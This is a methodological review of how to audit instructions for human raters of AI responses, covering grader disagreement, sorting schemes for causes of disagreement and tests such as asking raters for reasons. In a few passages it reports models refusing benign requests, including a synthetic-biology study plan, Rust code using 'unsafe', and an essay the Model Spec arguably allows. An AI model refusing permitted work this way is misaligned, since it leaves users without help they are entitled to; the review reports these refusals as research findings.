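The graders' disagreements with each other are closer to what an audit needs, because all three were given the same text. Pairs of graders agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the 5,000 responses. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.42, which is usually considered moderate. Part of the disagreement came from differences in general strictness, since Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of the responses and o3 only 35.5 percent. But the published rates suggest that o3 also flagged about 19 percent of the responses that Claude 4 Sonnet passed, which a difference in strictness can't explain.

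One split concerned a parent who wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The response listed mainstream science topics and left those two out. o3 passed it because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because leaving out well-established theories fell short of "factual accuracy and reliability". o3 applied the clause only to false statements, while Claude also applied it to misleading omissions. A sentence saying whether omissions requested by the user are acceptable would settle the matter.

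Another disagreement concerned the section "Avoid regulated advice". A user asked for a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm, and the assistant replied that it had no access to such algorithms but gave a simplified example. o3 classified this as financial advice and flagged the response for lacking a disclaimer. Claude 4 Sonnet classified it as educational and passed it. They seem to have differed on whether explaining how lenders assess applicants counts as advice.

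In a third case, a user asked the model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal acceptable under a clause that allows polite pushback against requests that run counter to the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation under an exception that lets the model transform text that users supply. Defining either clause more precisely might not help, because the graders needed a rule for which one takes priority.

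Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report that they checked the disagreements and that most came from different interpretations rather than oversight. But they give no count and no results from people grading the same responses.

### Other reasons why models split

Models can behave differently because their developers trained or deployed them differently. In the stress test, Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology, and the researchers attributed such refusals to a separate classifier that screens for biological risks. Rewording a specification wouldn't prevent those refusals. The twelve models also came from four companies with different rules and training data, so their disagreement can't be attributed to OpenAI's text. Comparing only OpenAI's models removes the difference in rules, but those models still differ in size and training. Some of the larger ones refused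 a harmless request for code that used the "unsafe" feature of the programming language Rust, while smaller versions complied. An auditor can reduce the effect of these differences by having every model apply a text supplied in its prompt, as the three graders did, although a model trained to be cautious may still read the text cautiously.

The researchers also designed the scenarios to produce conflict, asking for trade-offs and then pushing the requests towards extremes. This is sensible for finding weak points, but it means that the 5.1 percent does not measure how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use. A developer who wants that rate should run the panel on a random sample of the comparisons that raters will see.

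Making models choose A or B can also create splits. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between values, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. On questions about values in the abstract, the share of these neutral answers ranged from 48 to 100 percent across models. The study didn't involve labeling instructions, but it suggests that models on a panel should be allowed to answer that the instructions don't decide the comparison. A few models, however, chose neutral answers almost every time and would contribute nothing to a panel.

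### WhoSaidIt: comparing a model with existing labels

Some splits are plain mistakes by the models. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) reports such mistakes in a project at the language-learning company Duolingo that labeled what short sentences reveal about their speakers, such as whether the person is an adult, a man or a vegetarian. Annotators had labeled the company's collection of about 195,000 sentences in 22 languages under broad definitions. Experts then wrote more detailed rules, using GPT-4o to summarize patterns in a sample of the old labels.

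Relabeling everything would have cost too much, so the researchers used what they call disagreement-focused sampling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled part of the corpus under the new rules, and the researchers selected about two sentences where it disagreed with the old human label for every one where it agreed. One trained annotator per language relabeled the selected sentences without seeing the model's labels. This method needs existing labels, so it can't replace a panel before the first labeling round. It suits a developer who is revising instructions already in use.

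For the label "male", kappa between the old and new labels was 1.00 in Italian and 0.03 in English. The model and the old labels had differed on gender mainly over whether mentioning a partner, as in "My wife is smart", reveals the speaker's gender. The new rules say it doesn't. The model was following the new rules and the earlier annotators had followed the old ones, so many of these disagreements came from a rule change the experts had already made. The annotators also found unclear wording themselves by flagging borderline sentences, such as "I was vegetarian 10 years ago", and the team added a rule.

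The researchers later had four models apply the detailed rules to the same sentences. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.60 for "child" to 0.90 for "meat-eater". Many of the disagreements came from models that reacted to a single word against the rules, for example by labeling a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned someone's mom. An auditor who blamed the wording would have rewritten a clause that was already clear. In another run, which used the label "serious" without the detailed rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation discussed the worked example in its prompt instead of the target sentence in 76 percent of cases. An auditor could not see this problem in the votes but would notice it after reading a few explanations.

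### Measuring the room that principles leave

The stress test judged whole responses against a whole document. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, instead took one principle at a time. They wanted to measure discretion, meaning the freedom that a set of principles leaves to whoever does the labeling. For each comparison, they asked GPT-4o which response better followed each principle, and allowed it to choose neither. Each comparison then fits one of these descriptions:

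- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors a response, and no principle favors the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favor one response and some favor the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either response.

The principles determine the label under consensus and give no guidance under indifference. Under conflict, the rater has to decide which principle matters more. The researchers applied 21 principles to two datasets of safety-related comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and found conflict in 15 to 20 percent of the comparisons.

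They also calculated how often raters went against a consensus, a rate they call arbitrariness. It was 28.9 percent for HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent for the general preference labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. "Arbitrariness" is a harsh word for this, because the principles came from a separate project and Anthropic's crowd workers never received them. Anthropic had largely let those workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's judgment. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, as one would expect of a model compared with itself.

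The procedure is still useful for an audit if the auditor replaces the principles with the clauses of the instructions. Counting indifferent comparisons then shows where the instructions give no guidance, and counting conflicts shows where they need an order of priority. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles to reduce indifference will probably also create conflicts, so fixing one problem can worsen the other.

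However, using a single model as judge won't reveal ambiguity inside a clause. The invented necklace clause has two parts, "prefer the more helpful response" and "do not reward unnecessary detail". Suppose a model rates the long list as more helpful. Under the broad reading, the detail isn't unnecessary, so both parts are compatible with choosing the list. Under the narrow reading, the second part favors the short answer, so the comparison counts as a conflict. An auditor therefore needs several models for this procedure as well, and should compare their judgments clause by clause.

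### Borrowing from statutory interpretation

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted two legal remedies for rules that reasonable people read differently: rewriting the rule, and prescribing how to read it. They turned 56 principles that Anthropic had published for Claude into requirements for responses. Five open models then judged whether responses from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85 percent. One likely reason is that the rules don't specify when they apply. An answer about spreadsheet formulas indicates no desire, so a model could reasonably pass or fail it.

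The researchers wrote twelve strategies, based on legal practice, for how models should read the rules. The narrow strategy corresponds to textualism, which interprets a law by its wording, and the broad one to purposivism, which interprets it by its purpose. They tested the strategies on the five rules with the most disagreement. Disagreement, measured by vote entropy, was at or near its highest when the models received no strategy, but how much a strategy helped depended on the rule.

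An auditor can also use the strategies to test individual clauses. If a model changes its choice when told to read a clause narrowly instead of broadly, that comparison could depend on how raters read the clause. This test would probably flag the necklace comparison. But a model told to read narrowly will produce a narrow reading even if no rater would adopt it, so the test finds possible ambiguities rather than actual ones.

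To revise the rules, the researchers used one model to propose new wordings and another to apply each rule under all twelve strategies. The simpler of their two methods kept the wording with the lowest average entropy in each round and stopped when further rounds brought little improvement. The other trained the proposing model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text. On 5,000 new conversations, the best revision of a rule about cruelty reduced entropy from 0.265 to 0.027.

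The original rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revised rule says that it must not "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a pasta recipe, for example, clearly satisfies the revised rule and arguably fails the original. The new wording appears to have increased agreement partly by turning a duty into a prohibition. The rule's drafters may well have wanted that change, but the entropy score doesn't measure whether a rule has the intended meaning, so a clear rule with the wrong meaning would score just as well. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the rulemaker's intent.

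### Where models and raters may differ

The main limit of a panel is that its models may share a reading that people don't. He and colleagues took the conversations on which the narrow and broad strategies gave opposite answers, and checked how each model answered when given no strategy. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, and it dominated entirely for the rule to "minimize existential risks for humanity". A panel without special prompts would have shown almost no disagreement about those conversations, even though a narrow reading reversed the answer. If half the raters read the rule narrowly, the auditor would learn about it only from their labels.

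In a similar case from the stress test, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that the refusal conflicts with the clause "no topic is off limits" and with an example in the Model Spec about a tobacco company's business plan. One could defend the refusal by citing the clauses on factual accuracy. The text therefore supports both writing the essay and refusing, even though all five models refused.

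Raters could also disagree over a clause that is clear but easy to forget, even if a panel of models agrees on how to apply it. A model receives the full instructions with every comparison, while a rater often works from memory and gets tired. In the Duolingo project, the earlier annotators were usually right when they applied a label, but for most labels they missed many sentences that should have had it, often about half. Not all of these misses were oversights, because the final labels used to judge the annotators followed the revised rules.

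Buyl and colleagues roughly compared the priorities of people and models. From comparisons where principles conflicted, they worked out how strongly raters and models prioritized each principle, then calculated the share of principle pairs that the two ranked in opposite order. On HH-RLHF, this share was 35 percent for GPT-4o, 37 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Two random rankings would average 50 percent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same models ranged from 16 to 25 percent. These are 2024 models, and the study compared priorities rather than how people and models interpreted the same text. None of the studies described here gave the same preference instructions to a panel of models and to human raters to see whether they split on the same comparisons.

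A developer can run a small pilot to check whether a panel of models splits on the same comparisons as human raters. Suppose the panel splits on 100 of 1,000 comparisons. Raters label all 100, plus a random 100 of the remaining 900, and disagree on 40 of the first set and 10 of the second. At that rate, raters would disagree on about 90 of the 900 comparisons where the panel agreed, so the panel found only 40 of roughly 130 contested comparisons, or 31 percent. The comparisons that split the panel would still be a good place to start, since raters disagreed on them four times as often. If raters had disagreed equally often in both sets, picking comparisons at random would have worked just as well.

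## Sorting schemes for the causes of disagreement

After collecting contested comparisons, an auditor has to sort them by likely cause. Researchers have published several schemes for sorting disagreements, and the auditor can adopt one instead of inventing categories. But most serve other purposes, such as training models to predict disagreement, and some have no category for faults in the instructions.

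### Ten categories from preference data

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen contested comparisons of AI responses from MultiPref and 100 from HelpSteer2, and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. Each percentage is the share of contested comparisons to which a category applied.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
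| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors | 14% | 24% |

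Format covers disputes over lists and headings. In one example, the prompt asked how two styles of hot pot differ, and one response used a numbered list while the other used headings. Complexity concerns how much expertise a response assumes. The refusal categories overlap because two of them give the reason for refusing (safety or capabilities), while the other two describe whether one response refused or both did.

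The columns add up to 161 and 162 percent because a comparison can belong to several categories. For instance, a long response may also have more headings, and raters may care about both. Length alone therefore may not have caused all of the 38 percent of splits listed under verbosity. Even a perfect clause about length would settle at most those splits, and probably fewer, because raters could still disagree about the other features.

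Zhang and colleagues don't specify which sample these percentages come from. If it was a sample of 50 comparisons per dataset, the margin of error on 38 percent is about 13 points either way, so the difference between 38 and 44 percent could easily be due to chance. The difference in refusals is too large to be due to chance and probably reflects the prompts, because MultiPref includes some from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. Developers whose raters see different prompts will probably find different frequencies.

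To check the scheme, three of the researchers coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This measure is strict because it counts two coders as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of categories. Krippendorff's alpha with MASI distance, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. For example, if one coder enters "verbosity" and another enters "verbosity" and "format", their similarity is one third. Agreement was moderate on both measures, and outside auditors might agree less because they wouldn't know the scheme as well as the researchers did.

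### A feature is not yet a cause

Those reliability figures measure how consistently people name what differs between two responses, not whether anyone can tell why raters disagreed. None of the ten categories concerns the raters' instructions, since "task underspecification" refers to the user's prompt. A coder who suspected an unclear clause had nowhere to record it, so the data can't show how common unclear wording was.

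The scheme also lacks a category for rater error. Zhang and colleagues call their last class "annotation errors" in their paper's summary, but it covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts. They explain that raters may fail to notice these mistakes or may disagree about how much they matter. An audit has to separate these possibilities. If raters lack the knowledge to notice a mistake, the comparison is hard. If they all notice it but weigh it differently, they may have different values, or the instructions may not explain how heavily to penalize a factual mistake in an otherwise better response.

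It seems that a clause in the instructions could settle some of the published examples. In one, the user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and isn't sure what it means. One response explains that the thought experiment illustrates a problem with the "Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics", while the other describes the seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. A clause telling raters to judge from the user's point of view would favor the plainer explanation. Without it, a rater who knows physics could reasonably prefer the more technical one.

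Refusals are even better candidates for clearer instructions, because developers usually have a policy on them. In one MultiPref example, a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refused while the other helped. Raters who disagree about these responses may have different values, but they may also be guessing at a policy that nobody gave them.

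Zhang and colleagues argue that individual preferences cause most disagreements, and report that factors such as complexity, verbosity and interpretations of underspecified prompts influence more than 75 percent of them. That figure includes disagreements about prompts that raters with the same tastes may have understood differently. More importantly, when the instructions don't explain how length or format should affect an overall judgment, raters have to use their own standards, and their tastes will influence the labels.

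This matters less for Zhang and colleagues' main argument that developers should stop treating disagreement as random noise, because a split between two readings of a clause isn't random either. But to learn whether the disagreement would persist under clearer instructions, a developer would have to change a clause and collect new labels.

### Gaps in the guidelines for language inference

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts the reasons for disagreement into ten categories within three classes, one of which covers faults in the guidelines. The classes follow Aroyo and Welty's idea that disagreement can come from the text, the definition of the labels or the annotator. In the task studied, raters decide whether a premise makes a hypothesis true ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

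Their guideline class has three categories. One of these, coreference, covers whether both sentences refer to the same person, thing or event. In one example, the premise describes something that Nur Jahan built for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the hypothesis describes her husband as Prime Minister. Raters who assume that both sentences refer to the same prime minister see a contradiction, while others accept that the two men could have held the office at different times. Of 100 raters, 45 chose "neutral", 31 "contradiction" and 24 "entailment". The labeling instructions could include a rule about when to assume a shared reference.

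Temporal reference covers hypotheses whose truth depends on a time that the guidelines don't specify. The third category, interrogative hypothesis, covers hypotheses that are questions, which are neither true nor false. When the premise was "Where is art?" and the hypothesis "What is the place of virtue?", 59 of 100 raters chose "neutral" and 40 "contradiction". The guidelines didn't define a contradiction between two questions, so raters seem to have improvised based on surface differences in wording. Raters in preference labeling could similarly improvise if both responses are refusals and the instructions only cover how to judge answers.

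The other classes are annotator behavior and uncertainty in sentence meaning. Annotator behavior includes the tendency to accept hypotheses that add minor details and the tendency to choose "entailment" because the sentences share many words. Sources of uncertainty in sentence meaning include ambiguous words, implied or presupposed content, inferences that are likely but not certain, and typos or fragments.

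One researcher developed the categories while coding 400 items from the set that Nie and colleagues had relabeled with 100 raters per item. A second coder received training, and both then coded another 110 items. Their agreement, measured by alpha with MASI distance, was 0.69, and they shared at least one category on all but four items. They didn't need any new categories, which suggests the scheme covers this task well. But both coders had graduate training in linguistics, and the researchers considered such expertise necessary.

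In the published counts, 22 percent of first-round items with an identified source of disagreement fell into at least one guideline category, as did 28 percent of such items in the second round. These items came from sets with low initial agreement, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often guidelines fail in general. But they suggest that a scheme without a guideline class can miss a substantial share of cases.

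A gap in the guidelines doesn't always divide raters. In one item, the premise says that certain people cannot restrict the timing of a product's release after the product is issued, and the hypothesis leaves out that condition. The guidelines don't specify whether to judge the hypothesis before or after that point, but 90 of 100 raters chose "entailment". At least 80 of 100 raters agreed on a quarter of the temporal reference items and 15 percent of the coreference items. An auditor therefore can't assume that a missing rule caused a split.

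The boundaries between the classes are also partly conventional. In one item, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods, and raters must decide whether he thinks it's absurd. Jiang and de Marneffe put this under sentence meaning, because nodding makes agreement likely but not certain. Yet a rule about how likely an inference must be would guide raters here as much as a coreference rule would in the Nur Jahan example. Similarly, the researchers treat minor additions as annotator behavior, but a rule about added details could cover them. One hypothesis added "said the report", and 97 of 100 raters accepted it as entailed, while only 7 accepted another that added "all year round". An auditor who adopted the classes unchanged would therefore probably undercount the disagreements that better instructions could prevent.

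*From Disagreement to Understanding* keeps the three classes but focuses on ambiguity in the text. It treats accepting minor additions as meaningful variation, and relying on shared words as more likely to be error. It is a position paper and has no data on how consistently people can apply these distinctions. It also acknowledges that no established method separates ambiguous text from unclear guidelines or annotator behavior.

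The paper also divides ambiguity into lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic types. These types describe the sentences that raters judge, but an auditor can also apply them to the instructions. The word "unnecessary" in the necklace clause is lexically ambiguous. A clause such as "Penalize unsupported claims and opinions" would be syntactically ambiguous, because "unsupported" could apply only to claims or also to opinions.

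### Offensive language and legal cases

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) presents a scheme for subjective tasks and applies it to part of an English Twitter dataset about offensive language. The scheme has 13 subcategories in four groups: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Ambiguity includes sarcasm and rhetorical questions, while missing information includes posts that lost part of their thread during collection. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), reports that subjectivity was the dominant cause.

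None of the four groups is specifically about instructions. Suppose two raters disagree about whether a sarcastic compliment is offensive because the instructions don't specify whether to judge its literal words or its intended meaning. A coder could reasonably record the cause as "ambiguity" because the compliment is sarcastic, and the missing rule would go unnoticed. The high share of subjectivity therefore has the same limitation as Zhang and colleagues' finding about individual preferences.

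In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) compared which facts two legal experts highlighted in European Court of Human Rights cases as relevant to whether the state had violated a particular article. The experts' average kappa was only 0.24 across 76 pairs of cases and articles. The researchers combined earlier schemes into general categories and developed subcategories for legal texts with the experts. The resulting scheme separates causes in the data (genuine ambiguity, faults from the production of the text, and sensitivity to missing context) from causes in the annotator (noise and subjectivity).

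They then chose measurable stand-ins for the categories and tested how these related to agreement between the experts. The main source of disagreement appeared to be missing information about the legal context. For example, the experts wanted to know whether an allegation was the main one or a subsidiary one, and which part of Article 6 it concerned. Low agreement between experts is therefore not necessarily due to differences of opinion.

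The context category is too broad for an audit of wording, however. When Xu and colleagues mapped earlier schemes onto their own, they put Jiang and de Marneffe's guideline class in this category, along with missing information and difficult items. Rewriting a clause wouldn't fix missing information or make an item less difficult.

### Schemes for annotation in general

The closest published match to the four causes used here comes from Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. They reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams, and proposed five sources of problems:

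- Error: the annotator didn't follow the instructions.
- Ambiguity: the instructions don't contain enough information to determine the label.
- Impossibility: the item itself doesn't contain enough information.
- Subjectivity: the label depends on implicit values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions.
- Identity: the annotator isn't from the intended population, as when an AI labels data about human preferences.

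Two examples from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) help to separate ambiguity from impossibility. In a text that begins "Berlin decided", raters may label Berlin as a location or an organization. They understand that the name refers to a government, but need a rule for labeling such cases. By contrast, a rule alone can't settle whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech if that depends on who wrote it and raters don't know. A preference comparison has the same problem if the user refers to an attached file that raters can't open.

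Harvey and colleagues make their scheme practical by linking each cause of disagreement to possible remedies. They cite a study in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, even though the tasks may have been ambiguous or impossible. But they recommend the same remedies for ambiguity and subjectivity: better instructions or revised labels. These remedies suit a developer who wants raters to apply a single policy, but not a developer who wants to learn what different people prefer. They also report no agreement figures, because they based the scheme on a literature review and interviews rather than coding a dataset.

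Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works and divided the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Data factors include poor-quality or ambiguous text. Task factors include unclear guidelines, the interface, the rating scale and working conditions. Annotator factors include stable differences between people and inconsistent behavior. The survey organizes these factors by what a model of disagreement could represent. It combines earlier schemes rather than testing how reliably people can apply a new one.

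The distinction between systematic and random variation can still help identify rater error. The survey cites a finding that annotators were inconsistent about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. But the distinction can't separate unclear wording from value differences, since both can be systematic.

Raters can also classify their own disagreements, as in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic reasoning in online comments. Its annotators could classify a disagreement as an error, as subjective, or as "orthogonal", which meant they considered the different answers equally and simultaneously correct. Before error correction, they gave identical answers for 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the variable. After error correction, and with orthogonal answers counted as agreement, the figure was at least 72 percent for every variable.

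Much of the apparent disagreement therefore disappeared once the annotators reviewed it. Most of what remained was "subjective", which usually meant that the annotators had interpreted the comment differently. Those who chose this category accepted that the other answer rested on a valid understanding of both the comment and the annotation scheme. An auditor would need to divide these cases further, because unclear wording in an annotation scheme produces two valid understandings of it.

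### How the schemes map onto the four causes

The matches below are approximate. A dash means that a scheme has no separate category for the cause, though such cases may fall under its other categories.

| Scheme | Unclear wording | Value difference | Rater error | Hard comparison | No clear match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | – | Aesthetic taste | – | Errors in responses, in part | Underspecified prompts, verbosity, format, complexity, refusals |
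| Jiang and de Marneffe | Coreference, temporal reference, interrogative hypothesis | – | Reliance on shared words | – | Sentence meaning, minor additions |
| Sandri and colleagues | – | Subjectivity | Sloppy annotation | – | Ambiguity, missing information |
| Xu and colleagues | Missing context, in part | Subjectivity | Noise, in part | Missing context, in part | Genuine ambiguity, faults in the text, interface problems |
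| Harvey and colleagues | Ambiguity | Subjectivity | Error | – | Impossibility, identity |
| Xu and Jurgens | Task factors, in part | Stable differences between annotators | Inconsistent behavior | – | Data factors, interface, rating scale, working conditions |
| *ToxiREX* | Subjective, in part | Subjective, in part | Error | – | Orthogonal |

Hard comparisons fit these schemes worst, probably because many of the schemes come from tasks that depend mainly on understanding a short text. Raters who compare AI responses may also have to check a proof or a medical claim, so a preference audit needs a separate category for missing knowledge.

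Ambiguous text has no fixed place among the four causes either. If a rule could settle a split over a vague prompt, such as the PostgreSQL one, an auditor can treat the split as possibly caused by unclear wording in the instructions. If raters lack something that no rule can supply, such as the attached file, the comparison is defective and the developer should repair or remove it.

### A coding sheet

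An auditor can combine these schemes by recording the feature and the suspected cause separately. Zhang and colleagues' categories work well for the feature, and the four causes work well for the suspected cause. This sheet uses the necklace comparison and the invented clause about unnecessary detail.

| Entry | What the coder writes | Necklace comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The important differences between the responses, with the main one first | Length: 356 words and 53 words |
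| Clause | The clause that should decide the choice, or "none" | "Do not reward unnecessary detail" |
| Readings | Each plausible reading and the response it favors | Narrow: the short response; broad: the long response |
| Suspected cause | One or more of the four causes, "defective comparison" or "cannot tell" | Unclear wording, possibly also a value difference |
| Evidence against it | A finding that would make the main suspicion less likely | Raters explain "unnecessary" in the same way but still disagree |
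| Labeling record | The date, batch and version of the instructions | First pilot batch, version 1 |

Pradhan and colleagues point out that raters' understanding of the guidelines changes as they work. The labeling record matters because a disagreement between an early label and a late one may reflect that change rather than a lasting difference between the raters.

Coders should enter "unclear wording" only if they can write down two readings that favor different responses, or if they find no clause that covers the case. For a hard comparison, they should say which fact raters needed to check, and for rater error, what the rater seems to have missed. If they can't do any of this, they should enter "cannot tell", since a forced choice would make the audit look more certain than it is.

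Two people should complete the sheet independently and calculate their agreement on features separately from their agreement on causes. Otherwise, high agreement about length differences would hide that the coders were guessing about why raters split. Ideally, they should code features in both the contested comparisons and the random sample without seeing any votes, so that knowing about a disagreement doesn't influence which differences they notice.

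## Tests that tell unclear wording from the other causes

A completed coding sheet records only a suspected cause for each disagreement. The auditor needs new information from raters to confirm it, because rereading the two responses isn't enough. Six tests can provide that information, but most rule out only one cause, so an audit normally combines several.

### Asking raters for their reasons

The simplest test is to ask raters why they chose a response and which clause they relied on. If one rater writes that the user only asked about metals, and another writes that a gift also has to suit the recipient, they have understood "unnecessary" differently. If both write that the list would help someone choose a present, but one finds it tedious, they understand the word the same way but differ in taste. A reason that refers to something the response doesn't contain suggests rater error, while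 "I couldn't check the math" suggests that the comparison was hard.

Research on language inference shows why auditors shouldn't skip this step. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* collected raters' explanations along with their labels and sorted the explanations into Jiang and de Marneffe's categories of disagreement. Jiang and de Marneffe had assigned these categories by reading the sentences. Agreement between the two sets of categories was low, with an alpha of only 0.30, although two trained coders working from the sentences had reached 0.69 with each other. Coders can therefore agree on a cause that the raters' own explanations don't support. Some of the gap may exist because the raters who wrote explanations weren't the ones whose labels Jiang and de Marneffe had studied.

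In about 13 percent of the items, raters also gave the same label but understood the text differently. Preference labels can hide such differences too. Two raters may both prefer the long necklace response, one because the list helps the buyer and the other because she thinks "unnecessary detail" means repetition. They will disagree about a response whose detail is irrelevant but not repetitive, so it is worth asking raters for their reasons on some unanimous comparisons too.

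A rater who dislikes long answers may also adopt the narrow reading afterwards to justify the choice. Auditors can reduce this risk by showing raters the clause before the responses and asking them what makes a detail necessary. The question may make raters think harder about the clause than they would in ordinary work, but their choice can't influence their answer.

When annotators are required to give reasons, the reasons are often poor. Pradhan and colleagues report that Alonso and colleagues made written feedback optional after many crowd workers submitted unhelpful text. They also describe an experiment in which workers justified their answers and reconsidered them after seeing a counterargument. Accuracy generally improved, but spending the same money on more labels improved it further. An audit should therefore collect reasons only for a sample, but it shouldn't replace them with more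 labels, which would measure the split more precisely without explaining it.

### Repeating the comparison

Rater error should show up when the same person judges the same comparison again, but people often change their labels, and for several reasons. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) took 50 high-disagreement items from each of four language tasks: detecting offensive language, judging sentiment, language inference, and deciding whether a word refers to something. Sixteen raters labeled all the items twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own label 74.2 percent of the time, and two different raters agreed 66.7 percent of the time. Individual raters repeated between 67.5 and 81.5 percent of their labels, so the inconsistency didn't come from a few careless people.

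These figures limit what an auditor can conclude from one reversal. If each rater has a 26 percent chance of changing a label, at least one of two raters will change a label on about 45 percent of comparisons. An auditor who recorded "rater error" after every reversal would wrongly rule out the instructions as the cause far too often.

The offensive-language task had two labels, so the measure of persistent disagreement from Saravanan and colleagues can be applied to it. Different raters disagreed with each other 31.7 percent of the time, and the same rater gave inconsistent labels 25.6 percent of the time. The measure is therefore 2 × (0.317 − 0.256) = 0.12. It would be 1 if raters were split into two equal groups with opposite views and never changed their labels. On these items, at least, most of the disagreement seems to come from individual raters being inconsistent. The sample is small,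 and the researchers had picked the items for high disagreement.

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose 20 raters split evenly between responses A and B, then judge the pair again. If six of the ten who chose A move to B and nobody moves the other way, the A group probably missed something. If three move in each direction, the responses are probably close to a tie. The interval between judgments also matters, because raters may remember their first answer. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell steadily as the interval grew, one covering minutes to days and the other a week to a month.

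The study also proposed using repeated ratings to separate the causes of disagreement. Items would count as subjective if raters disagreed with each other but were consistent with themselves, and as ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled if raters were also inconsistent with themselves. To check this, two researchers read the items and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no significant relation to the measured consistency, but kappa between the two researchers ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, so the marks were a poor standard for the test. The study therefore didn't validate the proposal, and the researchers' low agreement is another reason not to assign causes by reading the items.

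### What a consistent rater can hide

The proposal also has a logical gap, because an ambiguous clause doesn't necessarily make a rater inconsistent. A rater who settles on a narrow reading of the clause will probably still read it that way two weeks later.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether preference labels reflect preferences at all, make this point within a broader argument. They distinguish four types of response:

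- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no opinion and answers because the task demands it.
- **Constructed preference:** the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out.
- **Measurement artifact:** the answer reflects a confused or inattentive rater, or a fault in the task.
- **Genuine preference:** the answer reflects something the rater actually values.

One paper proposes four consistency checks to tell unclear wording from other causes of disagreement. A rater can judge the same item at different times, equivalent items with different wording, the same responses in a different order, or several items that involve the same value. In one dataset the paper examines, a person scored a polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain by a stable preference.

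The researchers sorted 44 such repeats and attributed 57 percent to non-attitudes and 32 percent to constructed preferences. The two scores in each repeat differed by at least 15 points, so the percentages don't describe ordinary labels. The researchers also assigned the types largely from each item's content, which is the guesswork an audit is meant to avoid.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing inconsistent raters can change the majority's verdict. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the prompts. Some close majorities would also flip if the same number of raters were removed at random, and raters who score nearly everything close to 100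 have little room to be inconsistent. An auditor who deletes inconsistent labels as noise may still be changing the policy that the labels express. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. Their data are individual scores, so the 18.6 percent figure may not carry over to comparisons.

Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters may interpret the word "helpful" differently. One may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check, because they give the same answer each time, even when the order changes or the prompt is paraphrased. A rater who understands the word as the developer meant it, but values information above all else, would pass too. Consistency checks therefore can't show whether raters differ in how they read the word or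 in what they value. The researchers recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups.

It takes less work to write a comparison in which the reading and the taste don't favor the same response. In the necklace comparison, the narrow reading and a liking for short answers both favor the 53-word response. The auditor could write two new responses of 150 words each, one that only compares gold with silver and one that spends half its length on the recipient's style. A rater with the narrow reading should still choose the first. A rater who only likes brevity has no reason to prefer either. Each suspected clause needs a few such comparisons, since one choice could easily be due to chance.

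### Having raters judge the reasons

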